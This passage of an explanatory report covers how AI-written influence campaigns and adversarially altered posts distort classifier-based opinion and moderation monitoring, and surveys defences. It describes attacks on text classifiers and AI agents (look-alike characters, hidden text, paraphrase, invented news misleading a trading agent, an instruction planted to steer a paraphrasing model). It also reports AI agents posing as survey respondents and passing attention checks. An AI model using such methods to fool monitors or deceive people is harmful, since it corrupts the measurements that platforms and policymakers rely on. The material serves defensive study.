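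Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly on platforms that reward coordinated messages and do little to establish who is speaking. They note that people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. They also cite contrary evidence from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or voter turnout.

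They attribute part of that result to the limits of human labour. People could write only so many posts and could not keep testing which ones worked. AI agents could do both cheaply and around the clock. But the campaign's narrow audience suggests that reaching people was also a problem. Writing more posts doesn't by itself bring in more readers, so AI would also have to help operators join new communities and win followers there. Schroeder and colleagues think it can, but that is a prediction, whereas the 2016 finding was measured in a real campaign.

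There is better evidence about how AI affects the production of campaigns. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the analytics company Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepted that AI can raise the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but wrote that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. This doubt is compatible with the *Science* paper because it concerns what campaigns have achieved so far, while the paper is mostly about what they could achieve.

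Whether a campaign persuades the public may matter less for opinion monitoring than it seems, because the campaign can mislead the people who read the totals without persuading anyone else. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who had measured this kind of effect. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories about lavish purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. The campaign placed each story online, had influencers spread it, and relied on real people to pass it on.

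The stories contained unusual words, which made them easy to track. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before a false story about his wife's jewellery, and it was hard to discuss that story without the word "Cartier". The researchers used commercial monitoring tools to count the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and how many of these also contained a story's keyword. Across 11 stories over a year and a half, each invented story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

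That is strong evidence that the campaign changed what people talked about, because the keywords were almost absent beforehand. Many of the posts came from real people who repeated the story, so the campaign itself planted fewer than 8%. A keyword count can also include people who mocked or corrected the story. Linvill pointed out that policymakers may take such a conversation as a sign of what the public believes.

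## How misread and planted posts change the totals

An analyst who knows how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake can calculate the total it will report and can often recover the true figure. Correcting for these mistakes doesn't remove the effect of planted posts. If 40% of 100,000 genuine posts support a proposal, adding 20,000 planted posts that support it can raise the reported support to 50%.

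### From the true share to the reported share

Suppose a share p of all posts breaks a rule. A classifier with recall r catches a share r of those posts, and with a false positive rate f it also flags a share f of the rest. The share it reports is:

measured = rp + f(1 − p)

In the Bluesky sample described earlier, p was 2.7%. Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, which gives a reported share of 3.3%.

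False positives matter most when a category is rare. Dobi and colleagues, who built Pinterest's measurement system, considered a policy where 0.1% of views go to violating content. Out of a million views, 1,000 are violating, and a labeller with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the other 999,000. The total is 1,899, which overstates the true count by about 90%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

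An accurate total can still be misleading. With the same numbers, if an attack hid 999 of the 1,000 violating views, the labeller would catch one and wrongly flag 999 non-violating ones, giving the correct total of 1,000.

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small language models label tweets from a standard test set and found a similar result without any attacker.

| | Tweets against abortion | Hate speech |
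|---|---|---|
| True share | 67.5% | 43.0% |
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 43.9% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's total for hate speech was exactly right, although it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. The two errors cancel only when the true share of hateful tweets is about 43%. If that share fell to 20%, Zephyr would still report about 33%, so a company using Zephyr to track hate speech would see less than half of the drop.

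On abortion, all three models labelled many opposing tweets as taking no side. The set had only 280 tweets and the models are small and older, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. But errors of 24 to 40 percentage points are much larger than the shift that 20,000 planted posts cause in the opening example. An analyst who sees an implausible total should check the classifier before blaming a campaign of planted posts.

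### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a way to reverse the formula in 1978, for medical screening tests. Rearranged, the formula becomes measured = f + (r − f)p, which gives:

p = (measured − f) / (r − f)

For the Bluesky sample, this gives (3.3% − 1.5%) / (67% − 1.5%), or about 2.7%, which is the true share. Analysts usually estimate r and f by comparing the classifier's labels with human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade other systems' answers.

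Correcting for a classifier's errors can change its totals substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 incidents logged by UK police. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 22.9% (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 26.7%).

The corrected figure can be very imprecise if people have checked too few cases. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of this uncertainty arose because the false positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

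Reviewers must check far more posts to measure rare categories. If they examine 10,000 acceptable posts and find that a classifier wrongly flagged ten, the estimated false positive rate is 0.1%, but chance alone could have moved it by about 0.06 percentage points either way. For a category with a true share of 0.1%, the corrected figure is then uncertain by about 0.07 points, more than two-thirds of that share.

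Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure for this reason. It corrects the figure when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels could be mistaken for a real change.

### What happens when an attack starts after calibration

The correction works only if the recall r and the false positive rate f are the same in the new data as in the posts that people checked. Suppose 2% of posts break a rule, and the operator has correctly measured r as 0.9 and f as 0.001. The classifier flags 1.898% of posts, which the correction turns into 2%.

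Attackers then alter half of the violating posts, and recall on those posts falls to 0.1. Recall over all violating posts is now 0.5, so:

measured = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98 = 1.098%

The operator, who doesn't know about the attack, still uses the old recall:

(0.01098 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 1.11%

The platform would report that violations had fallen by almost half when they hadn't changed. Putting the new recall of 0.5 into the formula would again give 2%, but the operator can't learn the new recall from the classifier's output.

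Edwards and colleagues point out that some combinations of error rates produce impossible estimates, below 0% or above 100%, which shows that the rates don't fit the data. Here, 1.11% looks plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a language model that checked AI agents' handling of transactions reported no defects in one test, although people had confirmed 23. When the measured share is zero, no correction of this kind can recover the missing cases.

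A fall this large would probably trigger Pinterest's alerts, which can detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% of a policy's usual level. Finding the cause would be harder. After an alert, the system relabels the same content and experts check the flagged items that most influenced the estimate, but these would not include the violating posts that the model had called acceptable. Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, whatever label the model gave, which could reveal the attack. If 2% of posts break the rules, 1,000 random posts contain about 20 violations. The model would normally catch 18 of these, but during the attack it would catch only 10.

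### Carrying a calibration over to new posts

Recall can also change without an attack, as topics and vocabulary change. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) examined what analysts have to assume when they calibrate a classifier on one set of posts and use it on another. Analysts can assume stable error rates, meaning that toxic posts receive the same spread of scores in both sets, as do harmless posts. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on this assumption. Or they can assume stable scores, meaning that a post with a score of 0.8 is equally likely to be toxic in both sets.

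Wu and Resnick simulated data in which one assumption was true and then estimated the share under each.

| What really stayed stable | Classifier | True share | Assuming stable error rates | Assuming stable scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Error rates | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Scores | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Scores | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

With a weak classifier, a wrong assumption made an otherwise good estimate useless. A strong classifier reduced the error from a wrong assumption, which is a good reason to use a better model even when only the total matters.

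They then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022, using Perspective API and about 1,150 human-labelled comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The estimates depended much more on the choice of assumption than on sampling error. Towards the end of the year, that choice determined whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic. When Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores in May, the estimates that assumed stable error rates fell sharply, while those that assumed stable scores barely moved. The second result is more believable, since the comments themselves are unlikely to have become less toxic just as the software changed.

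Neither assumption holds after an attack. In the example where 2% of posts violate the rules, the share of violations among unflagged posts rises from 0.2% before the attack to about 1% after it. An operator who assumes that flagged and unflagged posts are each as likely to violate the rules as before would estimate that 1.2% of all posts do, which is hardly better than the 1.1% from the Rogan–Gladen correction.

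Wu and Resnick suggest trying two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. This is sensible for ordinary changes in the data, but agreement is less reassuring under attack because texts altered to fool one classifier often fool others too.

### Planting posts and hiding posts

In the earlier example of a debate with 100,000 genuine posts, 40,000 favour a proposal and 60,000 oppose it. If a campaign plants 20,000 favourable posts, there are 60,000 on each side, and reported support rises from 40% to 50%. Hiding 20,000 opposing posts from the classifier has the same effect, because it leaves 40,000 on each side. If the campaign can make the classifier label opposing posts as favourable, it needs only 10,000 of them, because each error removes an opposing post from the count and adds a favourable one.

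To raise support from a true share p to a target t among N genuine posts, a campaign must plant:

N(t − p) / (1 − t)

The next table compares the number of posts needed for different targets, assuming that the classifier makes no other mistakes.

| Reported support | Favourable posts planted | Opposing posts hidden | Opposing posts read as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
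| 60% | 50,000 | 33,333 | 20,000 |
| 75% | 140,000 | 46,667 | 35,000 |

Reaching a high target share takes a disproportionate number of planted posts, because each one also adds to the total. Planting is still usually the easiest option, since a campaign can write its own posts but can't normally edit other people's. To hide genuine critics, it would have to get a filter to discard their posts, for example by making the critics look like automated accounts.

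The 20,000 posts needed here are about as many as the comments against California's heater rules, but in a local debate with 1,000 genuine posts, 200 planted posts would have the same effect. Weighting posts by views can reduce the effect. If the planted posts received only 1% of all views, and genuine posts on each side averaged the same number of views, measured support would rise from 40% to 40.6%.

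The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't remove the effect of planted posts. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of supportive posts and mistakes 10% of opposing ones for support. With the planted posts included, it labels 50% of the collection as supportive, and the correction gives (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), which is also 50%. That is the correct share of supportive posts in the collection, but the analyst wanted to know what people think.

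### Why more posts don't help

Collecting more posts does not remove the error caused by planted ones. If one in six posts is planted, a random sample of 1,200 posts gives about 50% support, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. A sample of 120,000 narrows the margin to about 0.3 points, which makes the estimate look more certain, but it is still 10 points too high.

Large surveys have produced errors of this kind without planted answers. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey run through Facebook that received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, the survey overstated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

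Researchers sometimes express such an error as an effective sample size, the size of a random sample whose expected error would be just as large. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), a survey in India that typically drew 25,000 responses a week had a median effective sample size of 2. The 120,000 posts, 20,000 of them planted, have an effective sample size of 24 genuine posts.

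The designers of one of the American surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that theirs was still useful for comparing places and following trends. A survey that is always 17 points too high can show a rise correctly. But a flood of planted posts can distort the trend itself, because it may begin on a particular day and look exactly like a sudden change of opinion.

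Collecting posts from more platforms can help if the campaign isn't active there. If the analyst adds enough genuine posts from other platforms to reach a million, with the same 40% support, the 20,000 planted posts raise measured support to only 41.2%.

### When altered wording adds to volume

A campaign usually gains nothing by disguising the opinion in its planted posts, but rewording them can help if it gets more of them past a filter. Suppose a filter for spam and duplicates removes 90% of 20,000 planted posts. The remaining 2,000 raise support from 40% to 41.2%. If rewording gets half of the posts through, those 10,000 raise it to 45.5%. Rewording works by increasing the number of posts that are counted, so the campaign could achieve the same result with 100,000 unaltered posts.

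Altered wording can also make a classifier read a message differently from how people read it. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested this on a simulated trading system that used headlines to judge the mood about a company. They either replaced letters in the company's name with look-alikes or added text that the model received but readers couldn't see. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, mishandled 99% of the headlines with look-alikes and 67% of those with hidden text. Attacks on a single day of a 14-month simulation cut returns by about 3% on average.

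The look-alikes kept the system from linking the headline to the company, and they can hide a post from a keyword search in the same way. The hidden text reversed the mood the system detected, which in opinion monitoring could make criticism count as praise. This helps a campaign that wants to influence readers in one direction and mislead the analyst in the other, or one whose readers would be suspicious of openly false text.

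An attacker can combine a planted post with altered wording. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) added one tweet, a slightly reworded version of a real one, and misled three models that predict share prices. One extra tweet could matter because those models used a limited number of tweets for each prediction, but it wouldn't matter in a count of 100,000 posts.

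False news stories can manipulate an AI system more effectively than technical attacks. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), invented news stories led an AI trading agent to act as the attacker wanted 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text designed to interfere with the agent's instructions. The invented stories had the same signs of credibility as real news, so a filter that checked only the text could not tell the two apart.

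### Errors in later analysis

Analysts often use a classifier's labels to look for relationships, such as whether angry posts get more likes. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) tried this kind of analysis on 448,000 news comments that people had already labelled. The classifier, Perspective API, was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the researchers used Perspective's labels, but they found no such relationship with the human labels.

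Classification errors that depend on a post's content can push a study's result in either direction. Attackers cause errors of this kind because they choose which posts to alter. If only one party's supporters disguise their insults, a study could wrongly conclude that they are more polite than their opponents. Many researchers assume that classification errors only hide real effects, as they do in some simple analyses with random errors. Of 48 published studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, only one reported correcting for classification errors.

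An analyst can also distort the results without changing any posts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses tested. A dishonest analyst who chose among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt could have produced a statistically significant effect in 94% of cases where none existed. Anyone who commissions a report on public opinion should therefore ask which models and prompts the analysts tried, as well as which ones they used.

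### Having people label a random sample

The most dependable remedy for misread posts is to have people label a random sample of the same posts that the classifier labelled. The difference between the two sets of labels shows how far the classifier's total is off:

corrected share = classifier's share in all posts + (human share in sample − classifier's share in sample)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the method removes the classifier's bias because the sample and the full collection represent the same population. The classifier therefore makes the same mistakes, on average, in both.

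During the attack on the platform where 2% of posts break the rules, the classifier flagged only 1.1%. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 random posts from that period. They find about 200 violations, while the classifier flags about 110 posts in the same sample. Adding the difference, 0.9 percentage points, to the classifier's 1.1% gives the true figure of 2%. This correction works even if nobody knows that an attack took place or which posts it altered.

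The attack still widens the corrected estimate's margin of error, from about 0.11 points to 0.20. If the platform used only the human labels, the margin would be 0.27. As the classifier gets worse, it adds less precision, but the estimate remains unbiased. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the precision of such estimates can also depend on whether a language model's probabilities are kept for every label or only its top choice is kept.

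Wu and Resnick recommend using only human labels from a random sample to estimate a single total when neither side is rare. About 1,000 posts give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough for many decisions. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone protected better against false discoveries than 100,000 labels from a language model. Statistical corrections that combined both kinds of label also reduced false discoveries but missed more real effects.

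Human reviewers should label each post as it appeared on screen, or they may miss the same formatting tricks that the classifier misses. They should also decide before they see the classifier's answer, unlike the reviewers who checked Consult. One reviewer per post may not be enough, since Dobi and colleagues found that the majority vote of three reviewers scored about three points higher on F1 than a single reviewer.

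The sample must also be drawn before any filter removes posts. If a filter has wrongly discarded a third of the critics' posts in the earlier example, a sample of the remaining 80,000 will show 50% support, however carefully people label it, while a sample of all 100,000 would show 40%. Neither sample would include posts that a keyword search never found.

Planted posts are part of the collection, so a random sample of 1,200 from the 120,000 posts contains about 200 of them. Reviewers correctly label these as supportive and report 50% support across the whole sample. Their labels match the classifier's, so the correction is zero.

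Reviewers can't be expected to remove the planted posts by reading them more closely. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. An operator could also instruct the agent to push a poll towards a chosen result.

An analyst could instead survey a random sample of residents, which would give each person the same chance of being counted however many posts a campaign had written. But online panels, where people sign up to answer surveys, can also contain planted answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. On the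 platform with the highest rate, removing the suspected AI answers lowered the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI in surveys from 2.33 to 1.22. The most effective test was based on how respondents typed, which a reviewer can't tell from the finished answers alone.

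## Making the classifier harder to fool

Having people label a random sample can correct a total, but it doesn't stop abusive posts from slipping past moderation. Stopping them requires a classifier that is harder to fool. Developers can train the classifier on altered texts, switch off the parts of it that attacks exploit, combine its predictions for many versions of a post, or add a program that checks for signs of tampering. These defences often work well against existing attacks, but few researchers have tested them against an attacker who knows about the defence and plans around it.

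### Testing with an informed attacker

Researchers test an improved classifier more rigorously when they search for new alterations that fool it than when they reuse texts altered to fool the original. The two tests can give very different results. In the tests on gpt-6-luna described earlier, one defence stopped most hijacks but failed against an attacker who knew the markers around the article.

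Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, assume that attackers know the details of the detector. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. They add that developers often publish their detectors, and that attackers may be able to work out or steal the details of unpublished ones.

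They judge a detector D by two numbers, where P(D, a) is its performance under attack a:

average = mean of P(D, a) over all attacks

worst case = lowest P(D, a) over all attacks

Suppose one detector correctly labels 90% of misspelt posts but only 10% of paraphrased ones, and another correctly labels 50% of each. Both average 50%, but an attacker who can choose would paraphrase, getting 90% of posts past the first detector and 50% past the second. Nobody can test every attack, so a measured worst case covers only the attacks tried.

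### Training on altered texts

In adversarial training, developers alter texts to fool their own classifier, label each one correctly, add them to the training data and train the classifier again. The retrained classifier has new weak points, so they can repeat the process.

The usual mathematical description is a min-max objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

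Here θ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, x is a training text with the correct label y, and S(x) is the set of permitted alterations of x. L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the classifier f gives the correct label a lower probability. The "max" represents the attacker's choice of the most damaging alteration, and training adjusts θ to reduce the loss from that alteration. If a classifier gives an insult a 90% probability of being toxic, a common form of the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the worst rewording lowers the probability to 20%, the loss rises to about 1.61, and training tries to reduce that larger loss. In practice, developers use the worst rewording that an attack program happens to find.

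Altered texts used for training also need correct labels. For *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had people check 5,581 texts that attack programs had altered. The original label still fitted 81% of the abusive texts but only 51% of the texts from sentiment tasks. Developers who copied the original labels would therefore train a sentiment classifier with the wrong label on about half of the altered texts.

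Zhu and colleagues used TaeBench, their collection of altered toxic texts, to retrain the moderation tool Detoxify and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In a balanced version of the training data, they also included harmless texts that attacks had made look toxic, repeating them until both kinds were equally common.

| Classifier | Added training texts | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary texts |
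|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 75% | 56% | 81.4 |
| DistilBERT | Toxic only | 15% | 75% | 80.4 |
| DistilBERT | Balanced | 16% | 53% | 82.0 |
| Detoxify | None | 54% | 2% | 84.0 |
| Detoxify | Toxic only | 23% | 23% | 82.8 |
| Detoxify | Balanced | 23% | 4% | 82.4 |

Training only on altered toxic texts made both classifiers more likely to flag any text that looked altered. Training on the balanced set largely removed this side effect. Detoxify's false-alarm percentages are consistent with a test of just 126 texts, so they are imprecise, but a rise from two false alarms to 29 is too large to be chance. Filtering out failed alterations made little difference. When trained on the same number of unfiltered texts, DistilBERT missed 17% and Detoxify 23%.

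Most of the extra time is spent before training. Running 20 attack programs against one classifier took about 30 hours for toxic comments and 406 hours for harmless ones, of which there were far more. The finished classifier runs no slower than before.

Zhu and colleagues say this training helps against unseen attacks, but they don't report leaving any of their 25 attack programs out of the training data. They also tested with texts made in advance, so the results show resistance to such texts but not to an attacker who searches for new ones.

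In the Amazon study *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023), Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier before and after retraining it. The classifier sorted tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. Their attack program, ToxicTrap, succeeded 72% of the time at first, and 11% after the classifier had trained on ToxicTrap's own altered texts. When the classifier trained on texts from five other attack programs instead, ToxicTrap succeeded only 6% to 8% of the time and needed about 78 queries per text instead of 48. But recall on ordinary tweets fell from 71% to 64%, a loss that did not occur when the classifier trained on ToxicTrap's texts alone.

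Protection can therefore extend to an attack program that was absent from training. However, ToxicTrap swaps synonyms and changes letters, as the usual attack programs do, so its attacks were not of a new kind. Chai and colleagues conclude that adversarial training mostly protects against the attacks it has seen. The 2024 competition described earlier also gives reason for doubt. Although the RoBERTa classifier had trained on altered texts, two teams probably changed most of its fact-checking labels without changing the meaning of the texts.

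### Switching off part of the model

A model such as BERT contains attention heads, small components that pass information between the tokens of a text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the heads that cause errors under attack. They altered texts using a program with full access to the model and kept those that fooled the model. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and measured how the errors changed. Finally, they switched off the heads whose removal reduced errors the most.

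Researchers tested the effect of switching off attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each. They trained both models on Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, and on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups written by a language model. Switching off one head raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered Jigsaw texts by 70.4 percentage points. In Llama Guard 2, which has 1,024 heads, switching off one raised accuracy on ToxiGen by 37.3 points. Accuracy started near zero because almost all the test texts had already fooled the model.

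The next table compares this method with two kinds of retraining. One adds altered texts to the training data. The other slightly shifts the model's numbers for each word in the direction that raises the loss most, so it doesn't have to search for actual words. Each cell shows accuracy on ordinary texts, then on altered ones.

| Classifier and texts | No defence | Two heads off | Altered texts added | Numbers nudged |
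|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 66.0 | 88.7 / 65.8 | 95.0 / 42.7 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 83.6 / 59.1 | 94.9 / 69.0 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 83.2 / 35.0 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 29.8 | 86.5 / 58.9 | 86.9 / 38.7 |

Switching off heads gave the best results on Jigsaw, where the models relied heavily on a single head. On ToxiGen they relied on many heads, and retraining on added texts worked much better without reducing ordinary accuracy. The nudging method was fragile on Jigsaw, where RoBERTa reached 69% after one pass through the training data and fell to 12% after the second.

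Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that switching off heads lowers ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points. That figure is for Jigsaw with its natural mix of comments, of which only 7.9% are toxic. They did not measure the drop for Llama Guard 2. When they varied the mix, the drop for RoBERTa rose from 1.7 points with 10% toxic texts to 36.9 points with 90%. These figures imply that recall fell by about 41 points, which barely affects accuracy on the natural mix because toxic comments are so rare.

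The gain on altered texts also depended on what share of them were toxic. With two heads switched off, RoBERTa gained 87 points when 10% of the altered Jigsaw texts were toxic, but only 10 points when 90% were. This implies that the defence restored the correct label for about 97% of the harmless texts that the attack had made look toxic, but for almost none of the toxic texts disguised as harmless. BERT's figures follow the same pattern. On ToxiGen, the same calculation suggests that RoBERTa recovered about 40% of the disguised toxic texts.

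The benefit also varied with the group a text was about. On ToxiGen, switching off two heads recovered 41 to 43 points for texts about Native Americans but as little as 10 for texts about Chinese people. Each group had only about 50 altered texts, so smaller gaps could be due to chance. On Jigsaw, the most extreme results came from groups with fewer than 30. The researchers describe this as unequal vulnerability, although the figures measure how much the defence helped each group, not how often the attack succeeded without it. A platform that checked only the overall figure could leave some groups much less protected.

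Finding the heads takes one test run per head, and switching them off requires no retraining. Switching off the heads found on half of the altered texts worked equally well on the other half. But all these texts came from attacks on the unmodified models, so the study doesn't show what happens when an attacker searches for new alterations with the heads off.

### A guarantee for a limited number of changes

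Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change a label. Randomised smoothing, a common way to get one, makes many damaged copies of a post and lets the classifier vote on them:

g(x) = the label y with the highest Pr[f(z) = y]

Here f is the ordinary classifier, z is a copy of the post x with words deleted at random, and g(x) is the label that wins the vote.

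Suppose someone replaces one word in a post, and the program deletes each word with probability 0.9. In 90% of copies the replaced word is missing, so the original and the altered post produce exactly the same copies. Only the other 10% of votes can change. If the attacker replaces r words, all of them are missing in a share 0.9ʳ of copies. For a deletion probability p and an original vote share s, the label's new share is therefore at least:

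s − (1 − pʳ)

Suppose a 100-word post produces 4,000 copies with about ten words each, and the classifier labels 3,800 of them "hateful". That is 95% of the original post's copies, and with two possible labels, a label needs more than 50% to win.

| Words replaced | Lowest possible share for "hateful" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% |
| 3 | 67.9% |
| 4 | 60.6% |
| 5 | 54.0% |
| 6 | 48.1% |

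Replacing five or fewer words cannot change the label, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. This guarantee can fail only if the random draws are unrepresentative, which developers can make very unlikely by subtracting a margin. It does not cover replacements of six or more words, though the label may still stay the same. The guarantee also applies to wrong labels, so a mislabelled post will stay mislabelled if five or fewer words are replaced.

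This is the simplest case of the bound that *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends. The extended guarantee also covers inserted and deleted words. It counts changes in tokens rather than words, so a single look-alike letter that splits a word into several tokens can use up several of the permitted changes.

A guarantee like this requires a high deletion rate. At 50%, replacing a single word could cut the share in the example to 45%. But a classifier that receives only a tenth of a post has little information to use, especially if the post is short. Posts in the three collections that Chai and colleagues used average about 20 words, which would leave two words. Huang and colleagues delete more from long texts and less from short ones. On customer and film reviews, spam and unreliable news, this raised the average number of changes covered by the guarantee by more than 50%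 over earlier certified methods, with accuracy on ordinary texts at most 2% lower. The gains were largest for long texts, so they would probably be smaller for typical social media posts.

The vote also needs much more computing. Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 copies to choose a label and 4,000 to calculate a guarantee. A platform with a million posts a day would need a billion classifications just to label them. At a thousandth of a second each, that would take about 12 processors running around the clock. If a large language model took a tenth of a second for each, the platform would need about 1,200. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to language models and replaces random words with similar ones instead of deleting them.

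### Why paraphrase falls outside the bound

The guarantee limits how many words change, but an attacker only needs to preserve the meaning. The café customer's complaint, "The soup was awful and the waiter was slow", could become "Neither the food nor the service was any good", which changes at least eight of the nine words but is still a complaint. Changing just two words, "awful" to "lovely" and "slow" to "quick", turns it into praise.

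A wider limit would not solve this, because a guarantee covering eight changes would also require the classifier to give the complaint and the praise the same label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of edits only approximates the set of attacks that preserve meaning.

Chai and colleagues ask a language model to rephrase each post several times, then average the scores of the original and the new versions. If a disguised threat scores 0.2 and four rephrasings score 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.64, which is above a threshold of 0.5. The full system also combines several classifiers, gives less weight to scores that vary a lot, and uses adversarial training. Combining classifiers offers limited protection on its own. Chai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jin and colleagues in which texts made to fool one type of classifier also fooled BERT 90% of the time.

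They report better detection of hate speech, rumours and extremist posts under four attacks, including one in which a language model rewrites parts of the text. The hate speech test had only 100 posts, so each post counts for one percentage point. They also prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer, and this limit rises with the number of rephrasings. The proof assumes that the rephrasings keep the meaning and that the classifier is usually right about them.

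An informed attacker would try to break those assumptions. A euphemism may survive rephrasing, and a post could include an instruction that makes the language model write something harmless. The method also takes far more computing than a single classification, because a language model must write several new texts for every post. Finding a suitable model can be a problem too, since many advanced models refuse to process harmful text. Chai and colleagues used an open Llama model for this reason.

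### Recognising an attack by its traces

A platform can also try to detect that someone has altered a post, whatever label the classifier gives it. TCAB contains 1.5 million altered texts for training such detectors. Asthana and colleagues made them by running twelve attack programs against BERT, RoBERTa and the similar model XLNet on three sentiment tasks and three abuse tasks. They kept only the texts that changed the classifier's label.

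Their detector looks for three kinds of trace:

- **In the text:** unusual characters, punctuation or capital letters.
- **In the language:** words that a language model finds improbable in that position.
- **In the classifier:** unusual activity inside the model that the attack was meant to fool.

It recognised with 91.7% accuracy whether a text had been altered, and named the right program 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

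The test gave altered and ordinary texts equal weight, but on a real platform most posts are unaltered. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are altered and the detector is wrong about 8.3% of each kind. It would catch about 92 altered posts but also flag about 820 ordinary ones, so about nine in ten flags would be false. Removing posts on this evidence alone would be unreasonable, and reviewers would have to check many posts to find a few attacks.

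*Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, a companion study by Xie, Brophy and colleagues, left one attack program at a time out of the training data. The better of two detectors still averaged 86% accuracy across three omitted programs, with results ranging from 66% to 98% depending on the program and the texts. A detector also has to learn the traces attacks leave separately for each kind of text, such as film reviews or tweets.

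Xie and colleagues designed the method to detect attackers who use public toolkits with little effort, and did not test it on real attackers. An informed attacker could write a new program or have a modern language model rewrite the post in fluent prose, which would probably leave fewer improbable words. Attackers can also set off such detectors on purpose, as in the RedHerring attack.

The traces are more useful when a platform has several posts from the same account. If the error rate were the same and the detector's mistakes were independent, only about one honest account in 1,400 would have five or more of ten posts flagged, while nearly every account that altered all its posts would. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because someone who writes in dialect or makes many typing errors could be flagged repeatedly.

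Xie and colleagues suggest that if many accounts show traces of the same program, one operator may be running them. They also warn that a tool for linking a spammer's accounts could expose dissidents in the same way.

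## Detecting coordination and checking who is speaking

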